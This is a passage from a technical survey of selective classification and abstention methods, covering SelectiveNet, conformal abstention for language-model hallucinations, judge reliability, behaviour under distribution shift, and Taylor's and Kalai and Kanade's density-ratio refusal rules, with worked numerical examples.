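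SGR is still in use. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to identifying molecules from mass spectra. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) offers a different kind of guarantee. It limits the probability that the next accepted answer is wrong, averaged over possible calibration sets, and so has no separate δ.

### Training a network to refuse

SGR adds refusal to a network that was trained to classify every input. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) trains classification and refusal together. The paper compares this to an exam in which students may choose five questions out of ten. A student who studies only the five easiest topics should do better on them than one who studies all ten.

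SelectiveNet has one output for the label and another for the decision to answer. Training minimizes the error on the accepted images and adds a penalty if coverage falls below a target chosen by the developer. A third output, used only in training, labels every image. Without it, the network would concentrate on a subset of images before it had learned useful features, and would tend to pick the wrong subset. After training, the developer adjusts the threshold for answering on a set of unlabelled images, because coverage on new images can differ from the target.

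The selective risks on CIFAR-10 show the shape of a typical risk-coverage curve:

| Coverage on P | Softmax response | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% |
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% |

Refusing to classify the least confident fifth of the images cuts the error rate by more than four fifths with either method, so most of the benefit comes from refusing images, whichever method is used. SelectiveNet targets a coverage (the fraction of images it classifies) rather than an error rate, so a developer who wants a guaranteed maximum error rate still has to calibrate a threshold afterwards.

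SelectiveNet's advantage did not hold up well in a larger comparison. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 methods on 44 datasets of images and tables, and SelectiveNet was significantly worse than the leading methods in at least one setting. An average of the softmax responses of several networks always ranked first, and the plain softmax response of one network was close behind. At every coverage level, though, at least seven other methods were statistically indistinguishable from the best.

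Pugnana and colleagues also found that, on seven datasets with a rare class, most methods refused members of that class disproportionately often. At a target coverage of 70%, 11 of the 18 methods reduced the rare class's share of accepted inputs to less than half its normal share. A bound on the overall selective risk prevents neither this nor a high error rate within a small class.

They then used SGR to set the thresholds, with δ = 0.001. It worked well for loose tolerances but often failed for strict ones. The strictest tolerance was a tenth of the error rate of always guessing the most common class. At that tolerance, the observed error rate averaged about a third of the tolerance for the best methods, but about three times the tolerance for the worst. One possible reason is that SGR outputs a threshold even when it cannot certify the tolerance, whereas Learn then Test returns none.

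### Images of a class the network has never seen

Like other held-out bounds, an SGR bound applies only to P, even when it is computed correctly. If P contains no images of bicycles, the bound is the same whether the network would reject every bicycle or classify each one as a horse with high confidence. The outputs for the ten known classes must sum to 1 for any image, including a bicycle, and nothing in the training prevents a single output from being close to 1.

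A small share of such images can push the selective risk above the tolerance. Suppose a classifier answers 78% of the images from P and gets 1% of those answers wrong. Under Q, one image in ten belongs to a new class, and the classifier answers half of these, always wrongly. Its selective risk on Q is about 7.6%.

Pugnana and colleagues tested an extreme case, images made of random pixels, which a selective classifier should always reject. None of the 16 methods they tried rejected all of these images on all 20 image datasets. The averaged softmax response classified 70% of the noise images when thresholds were set for 99% coverage on P, and 22% when they were set for 70% coverage. Results varied widely between datasets. On one set of house-number photographs, most methods rejected nearly all the noise when the target coverage was low, while on a set of tissue images most of them classified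 nearly all of it.

Less drastic changes can also invalidate the bound. Zhou and Wang simulated six groups of inputs that differed in difficulty and calibrated a detector on three of them. When they tested it on the other three, the binomial bound failed in 11% to 30% of trials, depending on the tolerance, which is more than the 10% allowed by δ. When all six groups appeared in both calibration and testing, it failed in at most 1% of trials. They also calibrated a detector of AI-generated images on the output of four image generators and tested it on three others. It always exceeded a 20% tolerance when the new generators were the three hardest to detect, and never did when they included at most one of those three.

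Choosing the threshold separately for each calibration group and keeping the strictest one reduced the failures in the simulation to between 0% and 7%. But at a tolerance of 10%, coverage fell from 62% to 2%. The method also still provides no guarantee for a group absent from calibration.

Another possible remedy is a different score, such as the distance between an image's features and those of typical training images. Gogulapati found that this distance was worse than the softmax response at identifying the network's mistakes, and that adding it to other scores reduced the certified coverage. However, all the images in that experiment came from P, so the mistakes were on ambiguous images, and the result does not show whether the distance would help with unfamiliar ones.

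Angelopoulos and colleagues combine a CIFAR-10 classifier with a separate detector of out-of-distribution inputs. Their method certifies that the detector rejects at most 5% of images from P. It also certifies a limit on the error rate for the remaining images from P, where the classifier may give several possible labels for each image. In a test on 10,000 shrunken ImageNet pictures, the detector rejected more than 99%. That figure was measured on one particular Q. The certified limits concern only P and would hold even if the detector accepted every image from another source.

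## Language models that decline to answer

A language model can produce a fluent answer to almost any question, even when the answer is false. Researchers call such false answers hallucinations. The threshold methods for image classifiers can also make a language model decline to answer, but they need two changes because a language model can word the same answer in many ways. A developer has to use a different confidence score, and have a person or program judge whether each answer is correct instead of simply comparing labels.

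### Confidence in a written answer

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) scores an answer by how often the model gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. The system generates one answer without randomness and ten more at random, then asks the model how many of the ten match the first. For a question about the capital of Australia, the score is high if nearly all the samples name Canberra and low if they name four different cities. The paper does not use the most obvious score, the probability that the model assigns to its own text, because it depends heavily on the length of the text and becomes a poor sign of correctness in longer answers.

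Another common score, semantic entropy, measures how widely the sampled answers spread across groups that share a meaning. Neither score can detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

A system can also estimate whether its answer will be correct before finishing it. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to make this estimate at each point in a chain of reasoning, and the system stops when the estimate falls too low. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, the Phi-3 model solved 16% of the problems. When it abandoned 90% of them, 64% of its remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for simpler stopping rules. The paper's theorems compare the expected rewards of such rules and do not bound the error rate.

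### Conformal prediction

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues base their bound on conformal prediction, a technique that Vladimir Vovk and others developed. It makes any classifier output a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version. It needs n labelled calibration examples held out from training, and a score for how badly a label fits an input, such as one minus the classifier's probability for that label. The developer computes this score for the correct label of each calibration example and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score whose rank is (1−ε)(n+1) rounded up. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

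With 99 calibration examples and ε = 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If these examples and the new input come from the same distribution, the score of the new input's correct label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores (ignoring ties). With probability 90%, it is among the 90 smallest, so it does not exceed the threshold and the set contains the correct label.

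This argument works for any classifier, although a bad one will produce large sets. It requires only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 examples is equally probable, which holds for independent draws from P. Conformal researchers call the probability that the set contains the correct label "coverage", but that word is also used for the share of inputs that a model answers, so "hit rate" is a clearer name.

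The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new inputs. For any one calibration set, the hit rate is fixed but unknown. With 99 examples, it is below 90% for about 46% of calibration sets and below 85% for about 6%. A guarantee with confidence level 1−δ instead limits the share of calibration sets whose hit rate falls below the target to at most δ. In the example, using the 95th smallest score as the threshold would ensure a hit rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, but the prediction sets would be larger. A developer who calibrates once and then uses the model to answer a million questions will usually want this kind of guarantee.

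### From label sets to refusals

Conformal abstention applies a similar argument to refusals. The system answers when its agreement score is at least some threshold. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues choose the most permissive threshold for which

(accepted mistakes + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where n is the number of calibration questions. With 999 questions and a tolerance of 5%, the system may make at most 49 accepted mistakes in calibration. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the new question is a mistake too. A stricter threshold can only remove answers, so it can never increase the number of accepted mistakes, and the proof depends on this. The accepted error is then at most ε, averaged over calibration sets.

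The selective risk can still exceed ε. If the system answers 20% of questions, an accepted error of 5% allows a quarter of its answers to be wrong.

In tests with Google's Gemini Pro model, the method kept the accepted error within its limit. On a dataset with long answers, the agreement score led to fewer refusals than the probability of the text, but on short quiz answers the two performed about equally well. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give versions with a confidence level. The safety margin these versions need shrinks like 1/√n, compared with 1/n for the average guarantee.

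The simple counting argument fails for selective risk because a stricter threshold can raise the share of wrong answers by removing correct ones. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) construct an example in which an earlier method, which keeps the most permissive threshold that passes such a test, exceeds the tolerance on average even though all the data come from one distribution.

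To fix this, they start from a strict threshold whose error rate is known to be well below the tolerance, then use the calibration data to relax it slightly. Suppose the tolerance is 10%, and the strict threshold accepts 40% of questions with an error rate of 5%. With 1,000 calibration questions, the less cautious of their two formulas lets the system accept at most 20 more of those questions than the strict threshold does, so coverage rises by only about two percentage points.

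### An upper bound at every threshold

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) presents confidence-interval-based calibration (CIC), which aims to limit the selective risk with confidence 1−δ. CIC is close to the version of Learn then Test that divides δ among thresholds fixed in advance. The developer runs the language model on the calibration questions and records the semantic entropy and correctness of each answer. CIC then bounds the selective risk at each threshold, using either the exact binomial bound or Hoeffding's inequality, and keeps the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the tolerance. If no threshold qualifies, CIC reports that the tolerance is unattainable.

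Dong and Shinnou tested seven openly available models from 2023 and 2024 on CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions, and TriviaQA, which has quiz questions with free-form answers. They split each dataset in half at random 100 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. Some of the results with the exact binomial bound are:

| Dataset and model | Error rate when answering everything | Error rate / coverage at 5% tolerance | Splits with no threshold at 5% | Error rate / coverage at 10% tolerance |
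|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 4.4% / 66.1% | 0 | 9.2% / 86.5% |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 4.1% / 39.1% | 0 | 9.0% / 60.8% |
| CommonsenseQA, Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 5.5% / 4.1% | 86 | 7.1% / 13.2% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 4.0% / 62.1% | 0 | 8.8% / 99.9% |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 4.2% / 71.6% | 0 | 9.0% / 93.7% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 3.8% / 23.8% | 34 | 8.6% / 51.7% |

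The share of questions a model must decline to keep its error rate low varies widely between models. At a tolerance of 5% on CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-14B answers two thirds of the questions, while Vicuna-13B usually cannot answer any. The choice of bound also matters. With Hoeffding's inequality, six of the seven models had no valid threshold for a 5% tolerance on TriviaQA in any of the 100 splits.

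Vicuna-13B exceeded the 5% tolerance on average in the 14 splits where CIC found a threshold. The guarantee permits this because a split without a threshold counts as a success. When a model can hardly meet the tolerance, CIC tends to find a threshold only if the calibration sample is unusually favorable. The confidence level therefore does not apply to the cases in which the system answers.

The experiments also depart from the theorem, which divides δ among fixed thresholds. Their algorithm tries every score in the calibration data as a threshold at the full δ and keeps the most permissive one that passes. Dong and Shinnou call this fixed-sequence testing and justify it by arguing that the risk changes almost monotonically with the threshold. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) explains that fixed-sequence testing does not need monotone risk. However, this algorithm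 keeps testing after the first failure, where fixed-sequence testing has to stop.

The average error rates are not enough to tell whether this matters. For Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA, the error rate at a 10% tolerance averaged 9.2% across splits, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. If the error rates follow a bell curve, about one split in eight exceeded 10%, though part of that variation comes from the finite test sets.

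### Training a model to decline

A developer can also train the language model itself to say "I don't know". One such method, TruthRL, gives the model a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared this approach with thresholds on three models and three sets of factual questions. A trained model answers a fixed share of questions, so they adjusted the threshold on the model without this training until it answered the same share.

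TruthRL had the lower selective risk. Zhang and colleagues then separated two possible reasons. The trained model might have given more correct answers, or it might have been better at choosing which questions to decline. Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a threshold makes it decline 30 questions, including 24 of those 40. It then makes 16 mistakes in 70 answers, an error rate of 23%. If training corrects four of those mistakes, the rate falls to 17%, even though the model is no better at choosing what to decline.

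Of the questions that TruthRL declined, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong. Thresholding on semantic entropy gave almost the same figure, 84.6%, while thresholding on the average probability of the text gave only 59.5%. A comparison with only the weaker score would therefore have wrongly suggested that training made the model better at choosing when to decline. TruthRL's remaining advantage over thresholding came from better answers.

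Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models only to answer correctly and added a threshold afterwards. The threshold applies to the score from a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. This method had a lower selective risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its average across all 27 was 1.5 percentage points lower. The advantage is small, but a threshold also lets the developer choose the coverage. Retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for declining changed its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings. A held-out test can still bound the error rate of a model trained with TruthRL, but if the bound is too high, the developer cannot lower it by tightening a threshold.

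In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with Qwen3-14B. They trained a separate selector to recognize correct answers, using 8,000 of the model's answers. On TriviaQA, the model's own calibrated confidence gave 20.2% coverage and a selective risk of 23.0%. The selector raised coverage to 30.9% and lowered the risk to 14.5%. Reinforcement learning on the answering model gave no consistent improvement.

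### Who decides whether an answer is correct

All these bounds limit the rate of answers that the calibration procedure labels as wrong. For TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou count an answer as correct if a program rates its similarity to the reference answer at 0.6 or more. By this standard, Qwen2.5-7B gets 12.5% of all questions wrong. Zhang and colleagues use another language model to judge the answers, and find that Qwen2.5-7B gets 22% wrong even among the 73% of TriviaQA questions on which it is most confident. Differences in prompts and in the choice of questions may explain some of the gap, but the similarity test may also accept many wrong answers.

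Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show how to include the judge's mistakes in the bound. The judge either flags a wrong answer or misses it, so the true error is at most the measured error plus the rate of wrong answers that the judge misses. They checked 100 pairs of answers by hand for each dataset. On TriviaQA, a test based on shared words made no mistakes, which still adds about one percentage point to the bound. On the dataset with longer answers, the same kind of test made 13 mistakes, so they replaced it with a language model that rates similarity from 1 to 10 and required a rating of at least 7. This judge made four mistakes, which adds about five points.

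These additions apply to accepted error. For selective risk, one has to divide them by the coverage, so five points can become ten if the system answers half the questions.

An overly strict judge mainly reduces coverage. Exact matching, which Terven and colleagues use, rejects correct answers whose wording is not on the reference list, so the measured error is usually too high. A lenient judge is more dangerous because it makes the measured error too low. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which language-model judges detected fewer than 25% of bad outputs. If a judge detects a quarter of wrong answers and never rejects a correct one, a measured error rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of 20%. A larger calibration set would make the measured rate more precise but would not correct this bias.

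The missed mistakes may also be concentrated among the answers the system accepts. *SCOPE* (2026) lists known biases of language-model judges, including a preference for longer answers and for text that is predictable to a language model. A confident but wrong answer may well be predictable in this way.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) treats the judge itself as a selective classifier. It uses human labels to choose the judge's threshold so that, with confidence 1−δ, the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives stays within a tolerance. When the judge is uncertain, the system searches the web for evidence, and if that does not help, it passes the case to a person.

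### When the questions or the world change

A perfect judge would not help if Q differs from P. Terven and colleagues calibrated their selector on TriviaQA and used it unchanged on another set of factual questions, NQ-Open. Under their scoring rule, which penalizes mistakes, the system would have scored higher by declining every question.

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, gives a more drastic example from outside language models. Lee trained classifiers (boosted decision trees) on supply-chain records from before February 2020, calibrated conformal sets on records from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and tested them on records from after July 2020. The target hit rate was 90%. The figures are averages over 50 training runs:

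| What the classifier predicts | Number of classes | Hit rate, February–July 2020 | Hit rate after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Delivery terms (items) | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Delivery terms (orders) | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% |
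| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Each calibration set had more than 35,000 records, so bad luck in sampling cannot explain the drops. In a comparison using only records from 2018 and 2019, the drops were 6 to 143 times smaller. For sales groups and shipping conditions, the classifiers relied mainly on the document number, and very few of the later numbers had occurred in training. In the worst cases, the prediction sets became smaller while the hit rate fell sharply, so a system that refuses whenever its prediction set is large would have refused less often as its answers became worse.

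Standard tests for a change in the data flagged all eight tasks, including the sales office, where the hit rate hardly changed. Lee found that a classifier's dependence on its single most important feature was a better warning sign, although this worked for boosted trees and not for neural networks.

Lee also tried adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold as correct labels arrive. This method assumes prompt feedback rather than a constant distribution. It raised the hit rate for sales groups by 72 points, but the prediction sets then contained 74% to 89% of the 459 groups, which makes them almost useless.

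### Reweighting the calibration examples

Another repair weights each calibration example and the new input by its density ratio Q(x)/P(x). Lee cites 2019 work by Tibshirani and colleagues on this version of conformal prediction. The threshold is the smallest calibration score for which the calibration examples scoring at or below it have at least a fraction 1−ε of the total weight, which includes the new input's weight. If no score meets this condition, the prediction set contains every label.

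In the original argument, each of the 100 examples was equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the chance that an example is the new one is proportional to its density ratio, and the weights correct for this. The guarantee still averages over calibration sets, but it assumes covariate shift and a known density ratio instead of a single shared distribution.

Weighting also leads to refusals. Suppose that 99 calibration examples have a total weight of 99, that ε is 10%, and that the new input is 20 times more probable under Q than under P. The calibration examples hold 99/119, or 83%, of the combined weight, which is less than the required 90%. No threshold qualifies, so the set contains every label and the system has to refuse. This happens for any ratio above 11. With 9,999 calibration examples of average weight 1, it happens only for ratios above 1,111.

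In the COVID-19 study, a classifier told earlier and later records apart with more than 99.9% accuracy, so the ratio must have been close to zero for nearly all earlier records and very large for later ones. Even with the right weights, the system would probably have had to refuse almost every new record.

### Auditing the old model

Zhou and colleagues make no assumption about how Q differs from P, but they require a small labelled sample from Q. They use part of it to train an audit model, which predicts whether the old classifier is right about a given input, and the rest to calibrate the conformal sets. When there are two possible labels and the audit model gives the old classifier a 95% chance of being right, the set will usually contain one label. If it gives 60%, the set may contain both, and the system can decline to answer.

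Calibrating on a sample from Q restores the average hit rate even without the audit model. The audit model changes which inputs are missed. Zhou and colleagues describe a classifier that has memorized 90% of the inputs it will receive and fails on the rest. Its hit rate can be 90% overall and zero on new inputs.

They tested this on tissue images for tumour detection, where 10% of the images came from a hospital absent from training. With between 200 and 2,000 labelled images from the mixture, every method reached the 90% target overall, but ordinary conformal prediction fell well short on the images that were hardest for the old classifier. The audited versions did better on those images without much larger prediction sets. The guarantee holds only while later inputs resemble the new sample, so another change in Q would require new labels.

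### Certifying thresholds for known changes

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, study language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to identify what a bank customer wants. Their system, also called SHIFT-JEV, keeps labelled calibration data for each known input distribution and uses Learn then Test to certify a separate threshold for each, with δ = 0.1. It assigns a new input to the distribution whose examples are closest in the model's internal representation. If none is close enough, it uses a more cautious threshold.

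Here the assumption is that the input comes from one of the known distributions and that the system identifies the right one. For other inputs, Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible, so they measured how often the error rate exceeded a 10% tolerance. They used nine shifted test sets and three training runs, which makes 27 tests for each of two models:

| Rule for answering | Tests above 10%, Qwen3-0.6B | Tests above 10%, Qwen3-4B | Coverage on Q, 0.6B / 4B |
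|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT-JEV | 4 of 27 | 6 of 27 | 33% / 60% |
| Certified threshold on the highest probability | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 | 43% / 56% |
| Answer if the conformal set has one option | 14 of 27 | 9 of 27 | 54% / 74% |
| SHIFT-JEV's more cautious threshold for every input | 3 of 27 | 2 of 27 | 33% / 53% |

Most of the improvement for the smaller model came from a better score, which combines several signs of uncertainty. Assigning inputs to known distributions made little difference. Using the more cautious threshold everywhere gave the fewest violations, but Saeed and colleagues found this rule only after looking at the results and say it needs confirmation. The conformal rule did badly partly because it guarantees a hit rate over all inputs, not a low error rate among the inputs with a single option.

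At a tolerance of 5%, SHIFT-JEV had no violations, but only because it answered almost nothing. Its coverage was 0% for the smaller model and 1.4% for the larger one.

Under some shifts, no good threshold exists. On customer requests with 77 possible intents and on financial news topics, even among the 5% of decisions the smaller model was most confident about, 30% to 60% were wrong. In another test, Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, so every answer was wrong. With a tolerance of 10%, SHIFT-JEV still answered about 60% of these questions.

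## Refusing inputs that are rare in the training data

A threshold on a model's confidence fails when the model is confident about inputs unlike any in its training data. A refusal rule can instead compare how common an input was in training with how common it is in use. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a rule in an October 2015 post called *Conservative classifiers*. Taylor worried about a system that learns to make moral judgments from people's answers to ordinary moral problems, and then has to judge whether filling the universe with tiny smiley faces would be good. A low error rate on ordinary problems implies nothing about the system's accuracy on that question. Taylor's rule therefore lets the system abort, for example by asking a person.

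### A limit on the density ratio

Taylor assumes that the system knows P and can predict Q, the distribution of its next input. Let c(x) be the expected cost of relying on the classifier for input x. The developer does not know c(x) for any particular x, but a guarantee of the usual kind shows that its average over P is at most 1, in some suitable unit. Refusing always costs k. If the system answers input x with probability π(x), its expected cost on Q is

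Σ Q(x)·[π(x)·c(x) + (1−π(x))·k].

Taylor looks for the minimax policy, the π that makes this cost as low as possible for the worst c that the guarantee allows.

Because the average of c over P is at most 1, c(x) can be as high as 1/P(x) for one input if it is zero for all others. The answers on that input then contribute Q(x)·π(x)/P(x) to the expected cost. Spreading the cost over several inputs gives only a weighted average of such ratios, so the worst case puts everything on the input with the largest one. To keep the cost of wrong answers at or below some number d, the system must therefore keep Q(x)·π(x)/P(x) at or below d for every x. (This d is a constant that the system chooses, not the VC dimension.) Answering as often as this limit permits gives

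π(x) = min(1, d·P(x)/Q(x)),

and the worst-case cost, including refusals, is

d + k·Σ max(0, Q(x) − d·P(x)).

A small increase in d raises the first term by the same amount. It lowers the second term by k times that amount, multiplied by the total probability under P of the inputs that the system still sometimes refuses. The system should therefore raise d until that probability is less than 1/k, so the rejection rate on P never exceeds 1/k, whatever Q is.

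An error guarantee on P carries over to Q, with a larger tolerance, if the density ratio of Q to P has an upper bound. Taylor's rule creates such a bound by refusing inputs often enough that none is answered more than d times as often as it would occur under P.

The same idea underlies quantilizers, which Taylor had described a few days earlier. A 0.1-quantilizer picks a random action from the best 10% of some reference distribution, such as the actions a person might take, instead of the single best action. No action becomes more than ten times as probable as it was in the reference distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as large, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. This holds for any kind of harm, including kinds the designer did not think of.

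### Three kinds of question

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of questions from P and each mistake costs 100, which makes the average cost 1. Passing a question to a person costs 20. There are three kinds of question, and the extraordinary ones are much more common in use than in training:

| Kind of question | P | Q | Density ratio Q/P | Highest possible cost per answer | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
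| Everyday | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 100% |
| Unusual | 0.09 | 0.2 | 2.22 | 11.1 | 100% |
| Extraordinary | 0.01 | 0.3 | 30 | 100 | 7.4% |

When d is below 2.22, the system sometimes refuses both unusual and extraordinary questions, which together make up 10% of P. This is more than 1/k, or 5%, so d should rise. Above 2.22, the system refuses only extraordinary questions, which make up 1% of P. This is less than 5%, so the best d is 2.22. The system then answers an extraordinary question with probability 2.22 × 0.01/0.3, or about 7%. The worst-case loss is 2.22 + 20 × (0.3 − 0.022), or about 7.8. Always refusing would give a loss of 20, and always answering could give a loss of 30, because the classifier is allowed to be wrong on 1% of P, which may be exactly the extraordinary questions.

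Refusing every extraordinary question would raise the worst-case loss to about 8.2. Mistakes on unusual questions could already contribute 2.22 to the loss, and if the classifier makes its mistakes there, it cannot also make them on extraordinary questions. Answering 7% of the extraordinary questions therefore avoids some refusals without making the worst case worse. Taylor still finds it "somewhat worrying" that the system answers every point with some probability, and takes this as a sign of a flaw in the approach. This applies only to inputs that P can produce, because the rule always refuses an input in a blind spot. In this example, a developer who would rather refuse all extraordinary questions can do so with an increase of only 0.4 in the worst-case loss.

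The policy is the same for any refusal penalty k between 10 and 100. Below 10, the system would also refuse three quarters of the unusual questions. Above 100, a refusal is penalized more than a mistake, so the system would answer everything.

Taylor shows that applying the rule separately to each input in a series can be too cautious. Suppose the system can predict the next hundred questions, in order, with certainty, and they are 90 everyday ones, 9 unusual ones and 1 extraordinary one. When the extraordinary question is next, its predicted probability is 1, a hundred times its probability under P, so the system refuses it under the one-question rule. But the hundred questions taken together have the same proportions as P. The total loss from answering all of them is at most 100, whereas refusing that one question raises the worst case to 120. The better rule replaces Q(x) with the expected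 number of times x will occur in the whole series.

### What the rule has to know

Taylor acknowledges that the rule requires an accurate prediction of Q. If the system in the example expected Q to equal P, it would answer everything and might incur the full cost of 30. Taylor suggests choosing the policy for the worst case among several predictors when at least one of them is sure to be accurate. The rule also requires the probability of each input under P, but a developer normally has only a sample from P. For photographs or text, estimating that probability may be harder than the original classification.

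If each input includes the date, the system refuses almost everything, because every new input is later than all the training data and so has a probability close to zero under P. Deleting the date would help, but other details can have the same effect. In Lee's supply-chain records, for example, document numbers were enough to separate new records from old ones. The density ratio does not show which differences between inputs matter for the label, so someone has to decide which ones do.

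The rule also assumes that the total harm is the sum of the harm from each input. Taylor gives the example of a program that buys or sells one share every minute, while another computer records each decision as a bit and eventually runs the resulting file. Each trade is ordinary, but a particular sequence of a million trades could spell out a harmful program. The analysis also does not cover systems whose answers influence which inputs arrive later.

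One extension Taylor proposes is to ask people to label the kinds of input that the system expects to meet but cannot yet classify. Taylor and colleagues (2016) made this part of a wider research agenda, whose eight topics include identifying ambiguities in the training data and learning "conservative concepts". *Ambiguity Detection*, which cites *Conservative classifiers*, also proposes a classifier that extrapolates cautiously from known data. A more recent method by Soen, Husain and colleagues also refuses inputs according to a density ratio, but with a different numerator. It divides the density of an idealized distribution, on which a trained model would perform best, by the density of the data distribution. A low ratio therefore indicates an input that the model handles badly, which is not necessarily an unfamiliar one.

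### Using the hypothesis class

Taylor's rule does not use what the training labels imply about unfamiliar inputs. In the cable example, it would refuse a load of 50,000 kilograms because nobody tested one, although the labels determine the answer. Kalai and Kanade give an algorithm that uses the hypothesis class to avoid such refusals and needs neither P nor Q.

In their model a mistake costs 1 and a refusal costs a fixed amount α, as in Chow's rule. In the example above, where a refusal costs 20 and a mistake 100, α is 0.2. The learner receives n labelled training examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It first picks a rule h that fits the training data. It then chooses a refusal probability for each unlabelled input to minimize its worst-case average cost over the version space (all the rules that fit the training data). In the realizable case the true rule is one of these, so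 the actual cost cannot exceed the worst case.

This algorithm considers how many mistakes h would make if any one of the surviving rules were the true one, whereas the unanimity rule refuses every input on which a surviving rule disagrees with h. In the germination example, the rules are temperature intervals. Suppose none of 1,000 trials produced a seedling, and that of 1,000 new temperatures, 700 come from the same range as the trials and 300 are higher than any that were tried. The natural h predicts that seeds never germinate. The unanimity rule refuses every new temperature. Within the tested range, an interval that contradicts h must fit between two neighbouring trials, where there will usually be no more than about ten new temperatures. Answering all 700 therefore risks about ten mistakes, while refusing them would be as bad as 140 mistakes. Above the range, one interval could contain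 all 300 new temperatures, so answering them risks 300 mistakes, while refusing them is only as bad as 60. The algorithm answers nearly all of the 700 and refuses nearly all of the 300, which in the worst case is the equivalent of about 0.07 mistakes per temperature.

The algorithm finds the worst rule for a given set of refusal probabilities by training on an artificial dataset. The dataset contains many copies of each training example with its correct label, and fewer copies of each new input with the opposite label to the one h gives it. New inputs that the system is more likely to answer get more copies. A rule that makes as few mistakes as possible on this dataset must fit all the real training examples, and it contradicts h on as many answered inputs as it can. A standard optimization method then adjusts the refusal probabilities, and the two steps alternate. Finding the rule with the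 fewest mistakes is the hard part, because no fast method is known for many simple classes when the labels conflict. Kalai and Kanade suggest using ordinary neural network training for this step instead, but without a guarantee.

For a binary classifier, they prove that the expected cost on Q is at most

α·D + 2·(VC dimension)·log₂(3n)/n.

D is the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over all inputs that are more probable under Q. It is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they do not overlap. The first term is the amount the shift adds to the bound, and the second is a familiar learning bound for when Q equals P. In the germination example, D is 0.3 and the VC dimension is 2, so the bound is 0.06 + 0.046, or about 0.11.

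Total variation distance can overstate the harm from a shift, because inputs with a moderate density ratio may not be worth refusing. Kalai and Kanade therefore also prove a tighter bound, which replaces D with Σ max(0, Q(x) − r·P(x)) and multiplies the learning term by r, using the r ≥ 1 that gives the lowest total. This has the same form as Taylor's worst-case loss. If the learning term is 1% in the example with three kinds of question, the best r is again 2.22 and the bound is 0.078. Multiplying this by 100, the loss from a mistake, gives Taylor's 7.8.

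The resemblance comes from the proof, which considers a policy that refuses input x with probability max(0, 1 − r·P(x)/Q(x)). This is Taylor's rule, and applying it requires knowing P and Q. But the algorithm picks the refusal probabilities with the lowest worst-case cost, and those given by Taylor's rule are among the options. Its worst-case cost is therefore no higher than that of Taylor's rule, apart from a small numerical error.

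These bounds hold on average over the training and test samples, with no separate δ. Kalai and Kanade show that a bound holding with high probability would have to be larger by order α/√n, because if half of Q is a blind spot, the number of test inputs in it varies by chance, and so does the loss from refusing them. They also give a bound with confidence level 1−δ for a setting where an adversary replaces some of the test inputs drawn from P. In that setting, the loss is at most α times the share of inputs replaced, plus a learning term, even if the adversary knows h and the training data.

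PQ learning, which Rejectron achieves, limits refusals on P. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that under this definition the error term can shrink no faster than √(VC dimension/n). Kalai and Kanade get a faster rate by penalizing refusals on Q instead. They also extend their method to linear regression, where the labels are numbers, with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time.

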